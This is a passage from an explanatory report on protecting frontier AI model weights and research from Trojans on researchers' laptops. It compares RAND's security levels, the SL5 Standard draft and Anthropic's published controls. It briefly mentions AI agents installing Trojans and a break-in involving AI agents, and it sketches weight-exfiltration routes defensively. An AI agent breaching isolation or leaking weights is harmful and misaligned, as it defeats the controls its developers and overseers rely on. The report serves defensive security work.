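Level 5 allows up to 50 gigabytes per month to leave the isolated network by any means, including drives and paper. For a one-terabyte model, this is more than level 4 allows, but level 4's limit on network connections still applies, and several people must approve anything that leaves.

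Insights can't be kept off laptops the way weights are, because researchers have to read and write insights to do their jobs. The insight levels therefore put more restrictions on the laptop. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose limits on screenshots and on copying text into unapproved programs. They also suggest that build systems assemble the sensitive parts of a project only when a job needs them and remove the result afterwards, so that few complete copies exist. A Trojan on one laptop might then find only part of a training method.

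Level 4 bans outside coding assistants. An AI developer could replace them with its own model, but that assistant's access would still need to be limited by compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with broad access to the code may reveal information to people who aren't permitted to see it. An attacker on a researcher's laptop could also ask it questions.

### The SL5 Standard

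RAND's level 5 included measures that nobody had built yet. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn part of it into a more detailed design in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025 that worked with security staff from leading AI companies. The group wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Version 0.1, a draft dated March 2026 and released in May, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips.

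The design has one network inside another. The outer network, which staff use to develop and test code, is air-gapped from the rest of the world. It can include offices and data centres in several cities, joined by encrypted links. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the most capable models and every system that reads their weights directly. Each enclave must fit within a single site, and enclaves have no direct network connections to each other.

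In the earlier example, the researcher with a new idea for the learning rate would write the code at a computer on the outer network, in a guarded room without phones or wireless devices. Data from outside would wait in a separate staging area until it passed automatic screening, and people would examine anything the screening flagged. The researcher could try unreviewed code in a confined environment on the outer network. Before the code could run on a protected model, the company would have to test and sign it, and the chips in the enclave would not run unsigned code. Nobody could write or change code interactively inside the enclave.

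A Trojan on an ordinary office laptop would have no connection to the outer network or the enclave, and could get in only as part of something that staff imported. If it reached a workstation on the outer network, it could read whatever research that workstation could read but would still be outside the enclave. The design therefore protects weights with two barriers and most insights with one, although Thiergart and colleagues count research and software among the assets that need level 5 protection.

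As in RAND's levels, a hardware limit on outgoing data is the last defence for the weights. Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to set the limit according to the size of its models. They suggest several ways to work within a tight limit. The enclave could remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answer, or send out only a summary of the results. A protected model could also write a plan for an experiment, and weaker models on the outer network could carry it out.

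The hardest problem is training one model at several sites at once. The sites would need to exchange far more data than the limit allows, so staff would have to carry the data between sites on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible. They also ask whether several layers of encryption could make a long-distance connection safe enough to replace the drives.

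Current chips do not meet the draft's requirements. Signing each program is not enough by itself, because an attacker may be able to leak the weights by running several approved operations in a certain order, even if no single operation leaks them. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible solutions, checking the order of operations and combining operations into larger, fixed units. Gekker and colleagues want to go further and build a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all computing with them inside. It would communicate with the outside only through a very simple set of permitted requests. Gekker and colleagues rank the module eighth in importance on their research agenda.

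### What AI companies say they do

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls that the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's safety levels are its own and do not correspond exactly to RAND's. The company identified infected employee devices and tampered development tools as threats. It introduced more than 100 new controls but described only some of them. Four of those bear directly on workstations:

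- To get access to weights, an employee had to use a hardware key, give a reason and obtain a second person's approval. The permission expired automatically.
- Company devices allowed only approved programs to run.
- Changes to the most sensitive code needed signatures and, in some cases, additional reviews.
- The company limited the flow of data out of the systems that held weights.

Anthropic was fairly modest about these measures. It wrote that allowlisting and its EDR software together blocked "less sophisticated malware". It called the limits on outgoing data preliminary and hoped they would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed. It still had exceptions and bypasses to remove. State hackers who specifically targeted the company were out of scope, as were insiders who could get access to systems that process weights. A criminal who infected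 such an insider's laptop would presumably still be in scope, and the second person's approval would be the main obstacle.

This account is a year and a half old, and Anthropic expected to change the controls, so it is evidence of what the company did in 2025 rather than of what it does today. OpenAI's statement on the TanStack attack is more recent but much narrower. It covers package protections that the company had not finished introducing in May 2026.

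Companies have also published plans for protecting future models. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticised two of these plans as they stood in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI named no specific security measures for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Either company's actual security may be better than its public commitments, and both may have changed their plans since then.

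Outsiders have verified only part of this. Anthropic held several security certificates that require independent audits, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Such audits check that a company has suitable procedures and follows them, but don't show that a capable attacker would fail. Outside experts also reviewed an early design of the new controls and recommended improvements, but Anthropic did not disclose their findings. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of whether an attacker on an employee's laptop could get to a leading company's weights.

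The outside assessments that have become public are less favourable than the companies' own descriptions. A Financial Times report in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic no higher than level 3, though Anthropic questioned the basis for this. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that a company can misjudge how well it has isolated something, although that case involved AI agents, not a Trojan.

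### Can a connected company stop a top state operation?

In 2024, RAND concluded that ordinary commercial products and standard industry methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the experts it interviewed thought level 3 measures would be enough against every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operations.

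Level 3 assumes that attackers will occasionally have a previously unknown software flaw to exploit, but the most capable states may have dozens, and two independent layers are unlikely to hold against that many. Even so, a state that controlled every program on a machine would still have to get the weights out through a slow cable or send someone to the building. It might well succeed, but it would need more time and take a greater risk of discovery.

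Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues that companies cannot solve this alone. No existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced models and defend them against such attacks. Nevo proposes that the US government start with small secure sites that run models but do not train them, then spend tens of billions of dollars building full-size data centres. Market pressure discourages private investment on this scale, because a company suffers only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and a rival that spends less on security can move faster.

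Thiergart and colleagues are more hopeful about what companies can do themselves, but they doubt whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Their draft does not really contradict RAND's pessimism, because it removes the internet connection. It is mainly for a company whose most valuable models do AI research internally. A company that wants to sell access to the same models still has to connect them to the public, and the draft does not solve that problem.

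### How few people should have access?

At level 3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 copy them. Some of its experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless far fewer people had access, for example in the low tens. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

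Each person with access has a workstation that an attacker can infect, so a shorter access list reduces the risk from Trojans as well as from hostile staff. But a very short list makes the remaining people more attractive targets, and if they have to handle everyone else's requests, they may start approving them carelessly. RAND suggests that better interfaces can ease this trade-off. A hundred people who can only send questions to a model may pose less risk than ten who can copy it. This seems right for most research, although it does not help the people who have to move the weights between data centres.

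### Do limits on outgoing data work?

RAND's experts also disagreed about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

How tightly outgoing traffic can be limited depends on what the machines are for. A research job may send out only charts, scores and short messages, so a limit of a few kilobits per second could be tolerable. A public service might send customers a million tokens per second, which is 32 megabits per second at about four bytes per token. At that rate, an attacker who could replace the answers with pieces of the weights would have a terabyte in just under three days, and a limit low enough to prevent this would shut down the service. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs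 that have to leave, and that other controls are necessary where it is not.

Anthropic found that trying to set limits also helped by making it learn where its data was going. Knowing the normal traffic makes unusual traffic easier to notice, so even a limit too high to stop a theft can help the company detect one.

### How much research speed would the stricter levels cost?

Nobody seems to have measured this. The measures expected to most harm productivity and company culture were the most controversial among RAND's experts. In the later study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, opinions varied partly with participants' careers. Some participants from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential for defending against states.

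The burden would also differ greatly between researchers. Someone who starts a few long training runs per month would hardly notice a day's wait for a signature, but someone who studies a model's internals may change a few lines of code and check the result dozens of times a day. The SL5 draft would prohibit this way of working on the most capable models. That researcher could first develop the method on a smaller model in the outer network, but might miss behavior that only the larger model shows.

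AI agents that run experiments make the problem worse because they can write code much faster than people can review it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore let agents run unreviewed code on the outer network, in confined environments with few permissions. This avoids delaying research for review, but the company depends on those environments to contain any Trojan an agent installs.

Both Nevo and the SL5 Task Force propose to postpone most of the cost by preparing the strictest measures now and using them only when a model becomes important enough. This is sensible for buildings and chips, which take years to produce, but riskier for workstations. A company that waits until its models are valuable may already have an attacker on its laptops, and could carry the attacker's changes into the new isolated network when it moves its code there.
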